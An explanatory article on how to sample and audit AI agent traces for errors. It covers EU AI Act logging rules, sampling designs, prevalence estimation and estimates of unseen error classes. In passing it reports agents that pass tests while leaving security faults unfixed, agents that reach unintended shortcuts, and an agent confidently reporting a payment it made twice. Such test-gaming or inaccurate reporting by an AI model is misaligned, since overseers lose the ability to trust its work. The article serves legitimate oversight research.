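Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system after its release. The article specifies which fields to record only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include at least the times of each use, the database searched, the matching input and the people who verified the result.

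These duties do not apply yet. The EU delayed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, which cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the current dates:

- 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure.
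- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices and lifts.

Outside the public sector, these rules apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An agent that pays supplier invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on personal data, provides otherwise. Organisations that use the systems have a similar six-month duty under Article 26(6), according to the compliance guide *record keeping*. The retention period limits how far back auditors can search for a newly discovered kind of error. If the invoice company kept traces for only six months, it could not search them for double payments from the previous year.

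A log can meet a narrow reading of the EU AI Act and still leave out what an auditor needs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, timestamps and tool calls is not enough when people and AI systems share high-risk work. Many serious failures in such work come from confusion over who was responsible for a step or whether anyone oversaw it, and ordinary system logs rarely record either.

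## How should the actions to be read be chosen?

Reviewers can read only a small share of what agents do, so how they choose sessions largely determines which errors they can find. They can draw sessions at random or favour the ones where they expect trouble. Favouring one kind of session makes them more likely to find its errors and less likely to find errors elsewhere. They should usually draw whole sessions rather than single actions.

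### Simple random samples

In a simple random sample, every session on the list has the same chance of selection. Auditors can draw one without guessing what might be wrong, so it can turn up errors that nobody has thought of. *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of agents that choose and order products on web pages, drew 200 sessions at random. One researcher read some of them without a list of errors and noted where the agent departed from the user's request. That researcher then labelled all 200 using a fixed set of categories, and a second researcher checked the labels. The team used the reading only to suggest errors, and confirmed each one with a controlled test.

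A random sample can easily miss rare errors. If the invoice company reads 500 of the week's 10,000 sessions, each of the 10 double payments has a 5% chance of being in the sample. The sample has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of missing all 10, so the reviewers have about a 40% chance of finding at least one. This assumes, like the calculations below, that a reviewer who reads a double payment always notices it.

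### Sessions that every control passed

Auditors can also draw at random from only the sessions that no control flagged, so that they spend no time on errors the controls have already found. The gain is small if the controls flag few sessions. If they flagged 300 of the 10,000, leaving those out would raise every other session's chance of selection from 5% to about 5.2%. A flagged session may also contain a second, unlisted error, so it's worth reading a few of those too.

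Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for faults in code that had passed its tests. They collected 1,030 traces from agents that used GPT-4o-mini to write or repair code with known security problems. A researcher read the code whenever it passed the ordinary tests but failed an automatic security check, and confirmed 170 hidden failures. In one, the agent added a length check and renamed some variables but left the unsafe command it was supposed to fix. The code still passed because the tests used only harmless input.

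That is about one trace in six, but the rate in everyday coding could be very different, because all the tasks involved security and Bai and colleagues used what they saw in earlier rounds to choose later tasks. They also read only code that a security check had flagged, so they couldn't find errors that the checks missed. A discovery audit would include some code that passed every check.

### Aiming at a suspected cause

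Suppose the auditors suspect that time-outs cause errors, and 200 of the week's sessions contain one. If all 10 double payments are in those 200 sessions, reading 100 of them at random has about a 99.9% chance of finding at least one. Reading 100 sessions at random from the whole week would have less than a 10% chance.

This gain depends on someone already suspecting time-outs. The table compares the chance of finding a double payment with the chance of finding some other error that occurs in 10 sessions without time-outs.

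| Sessions read | Finds a double payment | Finds the other error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 from the whole week | 40% | 40% |
| 100 with time-outs, 400 without | 99.9% | 34% |
| 200 with time-outs, 300 without | 100% | 27% |
| 200 with time-outs, none without | 100% | 0% |

Moving 100 of the 500 readings to time-outs makes auditors almost certain to find the double payments and lowers their chance of finding the other error by only six percentage points. Reading only time-outs would make the other error impossible to find. Part of the sample should therefore stay random, however good the auditors' theory seems.

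In *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) also recommend including some random traces in every batch. They suggest exploring broadly at first and relying more on specific warning signs as reviewers learn about the system. They don't give a fixed ratio, because the right mix depends on the reviewers' goals.

### Stratified samples and possible harm

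In a stratified sample, auditors divide the sessions into groups, called strata, and draw some from each, which guarantees that small groups appear. If 50 of the 10,000 invoices were in a foreign currency, a simple random sample of 500 would contain two or three on average, and about 8% of such samples would contain none. With strata, the auditors could decide to read 20 of the foreign-currency invoices. Strata only help with differences that the auditors think to divide by, and they don't make an error scattered evenly across all the groups any easier to find.

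*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends starting with the 20 most recent failed runs, plus some apparent successes where the agent skipped verification, then expanding to about 100 traces that cover different tasks, outcomes, model versions, tools and durations. When reviewers can't answer a question from the first traces, they learn what the software should log. But in a discovery audit, a first batch of mostly known failures is poorly suited to finding errors that pass as successes.

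Another option is to make a session's chance of selection proportional to the harm it could cause. If the company used the payment amount to measure potential harm, a $50,000 payment would be 100 times as likely to be read as a $500 one. Reviewers would concentrate on expensive mistakes, but they could miss harms that the payment amount doesn't reflect. If the agent emailed a supplier's bank details to a stranger and paid nothing, that session would have no chance of selection. The company can avoid this by giving every session a small minimum probability of selection.

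### Recovering the true prevalence from an unequal sample

A sample that over-represents some sessions gives a misleading error rate unless the auditors correct for it. Suppose they read 100 of the 200 sessions with time-outs and 400 of the other 9,800, and find five double payments. Five in 500 is 1%, ten times the true rate of 0.1%.

The standard correction is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which dates from 1952. It weights each session by the inverse of its probability of selection:

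estimated prevalence = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ/πᵢ)

Here N is the number of sessions on the list, and the sum covers the sessions the auditors read. For each session i, yᵢ is 1 if it contains the error and 0 if it doesn't, and πᵢ is the probability that the sample would include it. Each session with a time-out had a selection probability of 100/200, so each double payment found there counts as two. The five double payments therefore count as 10, which is 0.1% of the 10,000 sessions.

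The correction works because a faulty session is selected with probability π and adds 1/π to the sum when it is. Over all possible samples, each faulty session therefore adds an average of π × 1/π = 1, whether π is high or low, so the estimate is unbiased.

A single estimate can still be far from the truth. Suppose one of the 10 double payments was in a session without a recorded time-out. That session would have a 400/9,800 chance of being selected, so about 96% of samples would miss the double payment. In the other 4%, it would count as 24.5 double payments.

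*Don't Match the Noise* (2026) notes that the method requires every selection probability to be known and above zero, and that very small probabilities produce large weights. The Hájek version of the estimator divides by the total of the weights instead of by N. Its estimates are no longer exactly unbiased, but they vary less from sample to sample. Neither version can correct for sessions that had no chance of selection.

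Medical researchers use the same correction because people with symptoms are more likely to get tested. *A Counterfactual Framework for Estimating Infectious Disease Prevalence under Repeated Testing* (2026) uses it to estimate how common an infection is, including among untested people.

Pinterest uses inverse-probability weighting every day to estimate what share of views go to posts that break its policies. Its sampling favours posts that are widely viewed and that a model rates as risky (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Using the risk ratings increased the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times, depending on the policy. Every post has some chance of selection, including new posts with no rating yet.

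Dobi and colleagues also used a simulation to test how strongly to favour risky posts. Selecting posts in proportion to their risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Selecting in proportion to the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as that, because a few posts with huge weights dominated the estimate. When the researchers made the risk scores less accurate, the estimates became less precise but stayed almost unbiased, so the main effect of a poor guess about where errors lie is that auditors must read more to reach the same precision.

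The estimator corrects for how auditors chose the sessions, but not for mistakes in reading them. If 0.1% of sessions contain an error and reviewers wrongly flag 0.1% of the rest, about half of the sessions they flag will contain no error. Pinterest measures violations of policies it has already written, so its results support using this method for estimating how often known kinds of error occur, but not for discovering new ones.

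### Outliers, clusters and suspicious successes

Auditors can also look for sessions that stand out, such as those that took unusually long or used many tools, but as Husain and Shankar point out, an extreme value may have nothing to do with quality. The double payments would not stand out in this way, because one extra call makes little difference when sessions average 20 actions.

Clustering software groups similar sessions so that reviewers can read a few from each group. The groups depend on what the software compares. If it compared the wording of the invoices, it would scatter the double payments across many groups. If it compared the order of tool calls and their results, it might put the sessions that follow the pattern "pay, time out, pay again" in their own group.

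Software can also help to find missing steps. *Insights Generator* (2026) uses an AI agent to search collections of traces for patterns, usually starting with 50 to 200 traces. A person or model must first suggest a step that might be missing. The agent then predicts what text a trace would contain if the step had been taken, searches for that text, and compares the traces that have it with those that don't. For the invoice company, it could search for account checks after a time-out and then look at the sessions without one.

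A suspicious success is a session that apparently went well but shows signs that it may not have. Dubois and colleagues include these in their advice on choosing traces to read:

- Read some traces in full. For others, read only the start and end, or about five turns on either side of an important moment, to cover more traces.
- Include traces of different lengths, because patterns may vary with length.
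- If the sessions have scores, read some from each category, including extreme scores, near passes, near failures and tasks whose scores vary widely between attempts.
- Deliberately read more from categories that are rare but important, such as conversations about a mental health crisis.
- Look at sessions with tool errors and those that came close to a limit on length or number of steps.
- Look at successes that took suspiciously few steps, and at agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. The agent may have found an unintended shortcut.
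- When a scanner reports only the problems it finds, read some of the traces it didn't flag.

This is good advice for a first look, but it comes from common practice, not from experiments comparing the methods. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that much of what researchers know about log analysis comes from informal experience. Several of the suggestions also require scores or known task difficulty, which are available for tests but often not for everyday work. A reviewer who reads only the start and end of an invoice session could easily miss two payments in the middle.

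### Unknown unknowns

Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* defines "unknown unknowns" as examples where a model is confident about its answer but wrong. When a model is unsure, people at least know to check its answer.

Many sampling methods choose the cases where a model is least confident. This often finds more errors per case reviewed, but it makes reviewers less likely to see unknown unknowns. For example, the invoice agent might be highly confident that it paid correctly because its second payment call succeeded. A sample of low-confidence cases would then leave that session out.

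*Beat the Machine*, a 2011 paper by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, studied this problem in a classifier that kept advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. In the paper's example, one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and the classifier correctly classifies 95% of pages of each kind. A random sample of 20,000 pages would include about 20 with hate speech, and the classifier would miss one of them. Reviewers would also have to deal with about 1,000 harmless pages that it had flagged.

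The researchers instead paid people online to find pages that would fool the classifier. At first, participants mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier flagged, because these were easier to find. The researchers then made finding missed hate speech a separate task and paid more when the classifier was confidently wrong, up to 50 cents a page.

In the hate speech test, the classifier was wrong on 27% of the pages that paid participants submitted. It was wrong on 9% of the pages in a comparison sample that reviewers checked, which had equal numbers of pages from each level of classifier confidence. In a similar test on adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. About a quarter of the errors that participants found were pages that the classifier had rated harmless with complete confidence.

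The two methods also found different kinds of error, and a model trained on errors from one was poor at recognising errors from the other. But paying people to search for failures can't show how common those failures are, because we don't know how likely any given page was to be submitted. Such a search is also closer to testing a system than to auditing its past actions.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, developed a method for searching cases that a model had already handled. Their main example is an image classifier that learned from pictures of black dogs and of cats in other colours. It learned to rely on colour, so it confidently labelled white dogs as cats. The search works as follows:

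1. Collect the cases that the model confidently put in one category, such as "cat".
2. Divide them into groups with similar features and similar confidence, and give each group a short description.
3. Have a person check one random case from each group.
4. For each group, add the average reward so far to a bonus for uncertainty. The reward is higher when a check finds an error and lower when checking is expensive. The bonus is larger for groups with few checks.
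5. Check a random case from the group with the highest total, update the totals, and repeat until the budget runs out.

Step 4 balances returning to groups that have produced errors against exploring those that reviewers know little about. On the pictures, the algorithm repeatedly checked white chihuahuas and brown dogs but checked white cats less often. It performed better than random selection, selection by low confidence and two methods that looked for outliers.

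Lakkaraju and colleagues say the search works only if the errors are concentrated in certain groups and the recorded features can distinguish those groups. Otherwise, it does no better than picking at random. In the picture test, the researchers created the blind spot themselves by removing whole groups of animals from the training data, which suited the method well.

The algorithm would work less well for the invoice agent. Even if the company put all sessions with time-outs in one group, only 5% of those sessions would contain a double payment. Reviewers would need to read about 18 of them on average to find the first double payment, and until then the algorithm would have no evidence that this group was worse than the others. If the traces didn't record time-outs, the company couldn't form the group.

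### Later methods and active learning

Later researchers combined the two approaches. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes software that learns simple rules that approximate how a model makes its confident predictions. People then see one rule at a time and try to find cases that break it.

"Slice discovery" methods look for groups of cases where a model makes many mistakes. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) lists many such methods and warns researchers to keep proposing a group separate from testing it. If auditors notice that three of five double payments went to the same supplier, they should check that pattern in sessions they haven't used yet, because with enough suppliers, dates and amounts to compare, some pattern will appear by chance.

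Active learning uses the labels reviewers have already given to choose which trace they read next. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes Error Discovery, a tool that does this for agent traces. As a reviewer labels traces, the tool updates the list of error classes, checks earlier traces for each new pattern and selects more traces to read. Husain doesn't report how many more errors reviewers find this way than by reading at random.

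*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) measured how much active learning can reduce labelling. It used predefined groups of online comments, some based on subject and others on readers' reactions, such as "disagree". With 250 of a possible 12,504 labels, the best system identified whether a comment belonged to the "disagree" group with about 86% accuracy. Because the system started with labelled examples of each group, the result shows that active learning can learn to recognise a known class from few labels, but not that it can find a new one. An invoice auditor could use it to look for more double payments after finding the first, but would need another way to find the first.

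Active learning often chooses the next case by low confidence, but this is a doubtful guide for agents. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1's predicted confidence was higher than its actual success rate with all three methods and on all five sets of tasks. Choosing sessions by low confidence could still work if failed sessions had lower confidence than successful ones, but sessions that failed with high confidence would remain at the bottom of the reading list.

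### Should companies score every trace instead?

Some companies that sell monitoring software argue that sampling is a mistake. Lacey writes in *The Tokenomics of Trust*, published by Splunk, that a 10% sample will almost never include the run that matters. Wells argues in *The Hidden Cost of Sampling in Agent Observability*, published by Galileo, that agents' failures are concentrated in the rare sessions that sampling tends to discard. Fiddler's *How to Discover Hidden Failure Patterns in Your AI Agent's Production Traffic* also recommends scoring every trace. All three companies sell models for doing this, and Splunk and Galileo promote the same one.

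Small scoring models have weakened the argument that full coverage costs too much. Wells estimates that scoring 10 million traces a month costs between about $10,000 and $790,000 with general-purpose models, but hundreds of dollars with Galileo's small models.

A discovery audit looks for kinds of error, and these often recur. If 10 sessions contain a double payment, a random 10% sample has a 65% chance of including at least one of them. Lacey is right about one-off events, however, since such a sample has a 90% chance of missing any particular session.

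Scoring every trace finds only the kinds of error that the scores measure. Fiddler recommends scores for groundedness (whether the source material supports the answer), faithfulness, relevance and toxicity. The invoice agent could pay an invoice twice, report accurately that it had paid it, and do well on all four, so the company would have 10,000 good scores and still not know about the duplicate payment.

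In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) found this limitation in an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. A language model scored every test conversation on whether the agent understood the customer, used the brand's tone and personalised its replies. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic pass/fail check flagged none, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 defects. Across several batches, people found 30 recurring problems. Half of these, including errors in the contents of the customer's basket, were of types that the scoring had no category for.

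The scoring model had detected many of these problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faults in the basket or in confirming the order, but 113 of them were filed under "brand voice". None of the notes affected the pass check, which covered only technical failures and a few fixed rules. The zero is therefore mainly evidence of a badly connected system rather than a scorer that couldn't detect the faults. Dubois and colleagues suggest giving scanners an "other" category with room for an explanation, which would have suited these notes better, though someone would still have to read them.

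A company could instead ask a language model to read every trace and report anything that seems wrong. This check is much broader than a fixed score, but people would still have to verify what the model reports. If the model wrongly flagged 2% of the invoice sessions, reviewers would face about 200 false alarms a week alongside at most 10 double payments. Wells acknowledges that there are too many traces for people to read them all and recommends software that automatically groups failures. Galileo sells such software, and Wells offers no test of how many unfamiliar errors it finds.

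The case for storing every trace is stronger. Fiddler warns that companies often discard traces at random to save money, which removes some of the rare failures from the record. The invoice company can store and score all its traces but have people read only some. The scores can then help set each session's chance of selection, as Pinterest's risk ratings do, as long as sessions with perfect scores still have a known chance of being read.

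## How many traces must be read, and what does finding nothing show?

How many sessions auditors must read depends on the rarest error they want a good chance of finding. Suppose a share p of sessions contains the error, and the auditors read n sessions at random. Each session is free of the error with probability 1 − p, so all n are free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of reading at least one faulty session is therefore:

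1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The invoice agent pays an invoice twice in 0.1% of sessions. To have a 95% chance of reading at least one of those sessions, the auditors need to read 2,995 sessions.

Reviewers also miss errors. If a reviewer notices the error in a share s of the faulty traces they read (their sensitivity), s × p replaces p. A reviewer who notices half of the double payments has to read 5,990 sessions for the same 95% chance of finding one.

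| Share of sessions with the error | Sessions to read, perfect reviewer | Sessions to read, reviewer who notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 119 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 59,914 |

An error that is ten times as rare takes about ten times as much reading to find. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI preregistered a rate of about 0.003% as their threshold for new misbehaviour in ChatGPT. At that rate, even a perfect reviewer would need to read about 100,000 samples.

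Reading each trace several times raises sensitivity, but often by less than one would expect. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had an AI reviewer read 110 faulty programs that had passed their visible tests. One reading flagged 10.7% of them, and eight readings flagged 30.0%. If every fault had the same chance of detection at each reading, eight readings would have flagged about 60%.

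At those rates, auditors would need to read about 28,000 different traces once each to find an error that occurs in one session in 1,000. If they read each trace eight times, they would need about 10,000 traces, or 80,000 readings. When traces are plentiful and the error recurs, reading new traces is more efficient than rereading old ones. Neither approach helps with an error that the reviewer never recognises.

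These sample sizes are for one class of error at a time. If 20 classes each occur in one session in 1,000, a perfect reviewer who reads 2,995 sessions has about a 36% chance of seeing all 20. The reviewer would need to read about 6,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing them all.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the auditors read 3,000 sessions and find no double payments. The error may still exist, but it is probably rare. To find out how common it could be, they look for the prevalence at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance, which means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

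95% upper bound on prevalence ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The bound is 0.1% after 3,000 clean sessions and 0.6% after 500. A bound of 0.6% would allow 60 double payments a week when the true number is 10. If the reviewer notices only half of the double payments, the bound after 500 sessions doubles to 1.2%.

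The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean sample would turn up less than one time in twenty. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on what the auditors knew beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%. If they find one case, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and if they find two, it rises to about 6.3/n.

A clean sample can be poor evidence that a repair worked. Suppose the company adds a control that should halve the double payments, from one session in 1,000 to one in 2,000. By Kaur's calculation, a clean sample of 520 is only about 1.3 times as likely at the new rate as at the old one, so it hardly helps to distinguish the two rates. The company would need 1,386 clean sessions before the result was twice as likely at the new rate, and 4,602 before it was ten times as likely.

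### Small populations and similar sessions

The formula assumes an unlimited number of sessions. In a real week the number is limited, so each clean session the auditors read leaves the faulty ones among fewer unread sessions. If 10 of 10,000 sessions contain a double payment, the auditors need to read about 2,590 for a 95% chance of finding at least one, instead of the 2,995 given by the formula.

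This reduction soon disappears as the list grows. With 100 double payments among 100,000 sessions, the number to read is about 2,950. The PCAOB likewise tells auditors that the number of items in a population has virtually no effect on sample size unless the population is very small. A company with ten times the traffic therefore doesn't need to read ten times as many sessions to find an equally common error.

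The correction applies only to conclusions about the sessions on the list. If the company wants to estimate how often the agent will pay twice in the future, the week's traffic is itself a sample, so the uncorrected figure of 2,995 is the right one.

Sessions that resemble each other reduce what a sample can show. Suppose the auditors pick suppliers at random and read ten sessions for each. If an error affects one of a supplier's sessions, it is more likely to affect the others, so ten sessions from one supplier are less informative than ten from the whole list. The usual correction divides the sample size by the design effect:

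design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of sessions per group and ρ is the correlation between sessions in the same group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. A sample of 3,000 is then equivalent to about 1,580 independently drawn sessions, and the upper bound on the error rate after a clean sample rises from 0.1% to about 0.19%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation when errors are rare, but similarity within groups always makes a clean sample more likely. Auditors can avoid the problem by drawing each session separately, at least for conclusions about the list.

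Counting actions creates the same difficulty, because 20 actions from each of 150 sessions aren't 3,000 independent observations. Kaur found that a result in Anthropic's description of Claude 2 has an unclear unit. The company tested 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported four prompts that drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. A reader can work out the share of prompts that drew such a response, but not the share of the 1,640 responses that were more harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

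### Discovery sampling in financial audits

Financial auditors use the same arithmetic in discovery sampling, usually when a single case would be serious, such as a forged invoice. The auditor expects to find no cases, but chooses a rate that would be unacceptable and reads enough items to have a high chance of seeing at least one case at that rate. For a 95% chance at a rate of 5%, this takes 59 items. *AS 2315* doesn't use the term "discovery sampling", but its example of 60 items without a deviation follows the same reasoning.

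A deviation is a departure from a prescribed control, such as a payment without the required approval. In the 60-item example, the PCAOB says two or more deviations may lead the auditor to conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is too high. Even one deviation raises the 95% upper bound to about 7.7%, so the auditor has to use judgment.

Counting deviations isn't enough. *AS 2315* also tells the auditor to consider:

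- the nature and cause of each deviation, including whether it was an error or an irregularity, and whether it came from carelessness or from misunderstood instructions;
- what the deviation might mean for other parts of the audit, with broader consideration if it was an irregularity;
- whether to change the other planned tests, if the sample doesn't support the reliance that the auditor meant to place on the control.

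The cause of an error matters at least as much for agents. One double payment in 3,000 sessions might be a tolerable rate, but if a retry fault caused it, the company should also check refunds and orders for the same fault.

Under *AS 2315*, if an auditor testing a control can't examine a selected item by any suitable method, the item ordinarily counts as a deviation. Similarly, auditors of agents could choose not to count a session as clean if its trace is missing. Otherwise, a logging fault that affects mostly failed sessions would make the agent look better than it is.

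### When nobody has defined the error in advance

Auditors' sampling tables give the chance of finding a kind of error that auditors could recognise before drawing the sample, such as a payment without the required approval. In a discovery audit, reviewers define the error after seeing a case, which changes what those probabilities mean.

A newly discovered error usually seems more common than it is. Suppose an agent makes 100 kinds of rare error, each occurring in one session in 10,000, and reviewers read 1,000 sessions. They will find about 10 of the 100 kinds, mostly once each. A kind found once will seem to occur in one session in 1,000, ten times its true rate, because reviewers estimate rates only for the kinds that happened to turn up. They should therefore estimate a new error's rate from a fresh random sample.

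Reviewers may also have missed cases of the error in traces they read before they knew what to look for. They need to reread those traces with the new definition before they say how many contain the error.

If reviewers read 3,000 sessions and report nothing wrong, the 0.1% bound covers only errors that they would have recognised. Auditors can plant known errors to measure how often reviewers catch them, but a reviewer who spots a planted double payment might still miss an unfamiliar kind of mistake. The PCAOB classes an auditor's failure to recognise an error in a document as a nonsampling risk (it is amending this wording from 15 December 2026). This risk remains even when the auditor examines every item.

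### Estimating the classes that nobody has seen

Auditors can estimate how much they have missed from the classes of error they have seen only once. If almost every error they find belongs to a familiar class, there is probably little left to discover. If many classes have turned up just once, other classes have probably not turned up at all. The Good–Turing estimate puts a number on this:

chance that the next error belongs to a new class ≈ f₁/n

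n is the number of errors found, and f₁ is the number of classes seen exactly once. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method during their wartime work on the Enigma cipher.

To see why the estimate works, suppose one class makes up a share q of all errors. The chance that it is absent from the first n errors and then appears in the next one is q(1 − q)ⁿ. The chance that it appears exactly once among the first n is nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing the second expression by n gives almost the same value as the first, since 1 − q is close to 1 for a rare class. Summing over all classes gives the estimate. It is too high on average, by at most 1/n. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) develops an alternative with less bias.

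Chao's estimate gives a lower bound on the number of unseen classes:

unseen classes ≥ f₁²/(2f₂), approximately

Here f₂ is the number of classes seen exactly twice. Suppose the auditors have found 300 errors, with 12 classes seen once and 6 seen twice. The chance that the next error belongs to a new class is about 12/300, or 4%. The number of unseen classes is at least about 12²/(2 × 6) = 12.

Chao's formula is accurate when all the rare classes are equally common. If each appears λ times on average in a sample of this size, the numbers of classes seen zero, one and two times are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. The number unseen therefore equals the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. If some classes are much rarer than others, the formula underestimates the number unseen, so its result is only a lower bound.

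The 4% is a chance per error. If the 300 errors came from 6,000 sessions with at most one error each, the chance that the next session contains a new class is 12/6,000, or 0.2%. Li and colleagues proposed estimating this per-session chance. At that rate, the auditors should expect to read about 500 more sessions before they find a new class.

The auditors can also estimate how many new classes they would find by reading more. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) takes a formula for this from ecology. Here it predicts about three new classes in the next 100 errors and about eight in the next 300. Ecologists usually advise against predicting beyond twice the original sample size. The auditors can weigh eight new classes against the work of reading another 6,000 sessions, which is a better basis for stopping than not having found anything new lately.

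All these numbers are uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses Good–Turing to analyse arbitrary facts in training data, gives an error bound that holds for any set of classes. With 300 errors, the 95% bound is about 30 percentage points either way, too wide to be useful. A common large-sample approximation gives a range of about 1% to 7%, but this approximation is rough when only 12 classes have appeared once.

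If every class found so far has appeared at least twice, f₁ is zero, and so is the estimated chance of finding a new class. The auditors may still have missed one. For example, a class that makes up 1% of errors has about a 5% chance of being absent from a sample of 300 errors.

### Software testing as species discovery

Böhme brought these methods from ecology into software testing. An ecologist catches insects, identifies their species and estimates how many species are still uncaught. A fuzzer is a program that tests software with large numbers of generated inputs. Each input corresponds to an insect, and the path it takes through the code corresponds to the insect's species.

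In one test, Böhme ran a fuzzer on an image-processing library called libjpeg-turbo:

| Time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Paths seen twice | Chance that the next input takes a new path | Estimated share of paths found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 70 | 7 in a million | 77.6% |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 42 | 0.8 in a million | 97.9% |

The 12-hour figures imply a total of about 6,370 paths. After a week the fuzzer had found only 5,392, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. The early estimate was therefore much too high, even though Chao's method is meant to give a lower bound.

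The method can also give an estimate when testing finds no errors. Böhme classifies every input, including harmless ones. Any input that would reveal a first error must belong to a class not yet seen, so the chance that the next input belongs to a new class is an upper estimate of the chance that it reveals an error. An invoice auditor could similarly group all sessions by their sequence of tool calls. This would work only if reviewers could recognise the error when they saw it. It could also fail because a double payment might follow a sequence that also occurs in harmless sessions.

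Across six programs, Böhme found that the estimates were least reliable in the first few hours and generally improved as testing continued. Sometimes the number of paths seemed to level off before suddenly rising again. On one program, libxml2, the average number of paths found rose from about 7,600 to 10,800 when Böhme extended the tests from 96 hours to 33 days.

Good–Turing can also go wrong when one sample contains several linked discoveries. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the 100th test reaches a new part of a program and covers about 1,000 new pieces of code. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

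One solution is to count the tests that contain at least one item seen only once, instead of counting the items. The estimate then rises only from 0.02 to 0.03. On eight real programs, this method's median error was one-fifth of Good–Turing's. If one session contains five new kinds of error, auditors should likewise count it as one session with something new.

### What counts as one class

Researchers have applied these estimators to language models, mostly to measure how varied their answers are. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses them to estimate how many different meanings a model's answers to one question could have. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) uses 15 answers to a question to predict how many new meanings the next five would add. Chao's estimate is too high for this purpose because it covers all unseen meanings, few of which would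 appear in five answers. For the same reason, auditors who estimate 12 unseen classes shouldn't expect to find them all in the next batch.

The results depend heavily on how finely people divide the classes. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that counting paraphrases as separate items raises the number of items seen once, and so raises the estimated chance of finding something new. Suppose 6 of the 12 once-seen classes in the auditors' example are common errors under different names. The estimated chance of a new class then falls from 4% to 2%, and the lower bound on unseen classes falls from 12 to 3.

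*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports a similar effect in data from wearable sensors. The same recordings were divided by activity, then by activity and sensor tilt, and then by activity, tilt and intensity of movement. As the number of classes rose from 14 to 44 to 78, the share of data in classes with too few examples rose too. Auditors should therefore decide how to merge classes before they calculate anything, and report how the estimate changes under a broader or narrower rule.

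Published lists of model errors don't show how quickly new classes stop appearing as more failures are read. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) compares three lists that have between 8 and 20 classes each and cover roughly 10,000 to 300,000 failures. The lists could be short because models fail in few ways or because the researchers preferred broad classes. The paper suggests drawing repeated subsamples of different sizes from one system's failures and plotting how many classes appear in each. An organisation that keeps its audit records could do this easily.

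### Two reviewers reading the same traces

Good–Turing and Chao's estimate deal with classes of error that haven't appeared in the sample. Capture–recapture instead estimates how many errors reviewers missed in the traces they read. Ecologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch and checking how many marked ones appear in a second catch.

For traces, two reviewers read the same sample without consulting each other. Suppose the first finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. The first reviewer found 18 of the second's 24 errors, which suggests a sensitivity of 75%. If 30 errors are 75% of the total, the total is 40:

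estimated total = (first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors) / errors both found

Together they found 36 different errors, so about four remain.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers find errors independently, so the second reviewer is no more likely to find an error the first one found than any other error. In practice, some errors are easier for everyone to find than others, so the reviewers agree too often and the estimate is too low. In Dong's test, 57 of the 110 faulty programs went unflagged in all 20 readings by three families of AI models. Two reviewers with such shared blind spots could agree almost perfectly and still miss half the errors.

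Reviewers who work in different ways are a better choice. In another of Dong's tests, a program that compared data with its documentation flagged 92 of 140 faulty items, and an AI reviewer flagged 65. Both flagged 45 of the faulty items, so capture–recapture would estimate a total of 133, fairly close to the true 140.

But if the reviewers specialise too much, they rarely find the same errors and the estimate becomes too high. When Dong tested scientific reports, a program that compared numbers with their sources flagged none of the 25 false results that were consistent across all the files, while the AI reviewer flagged 23. Because the two flagged none of the same errors in this group, the formula would require dividing by zero.

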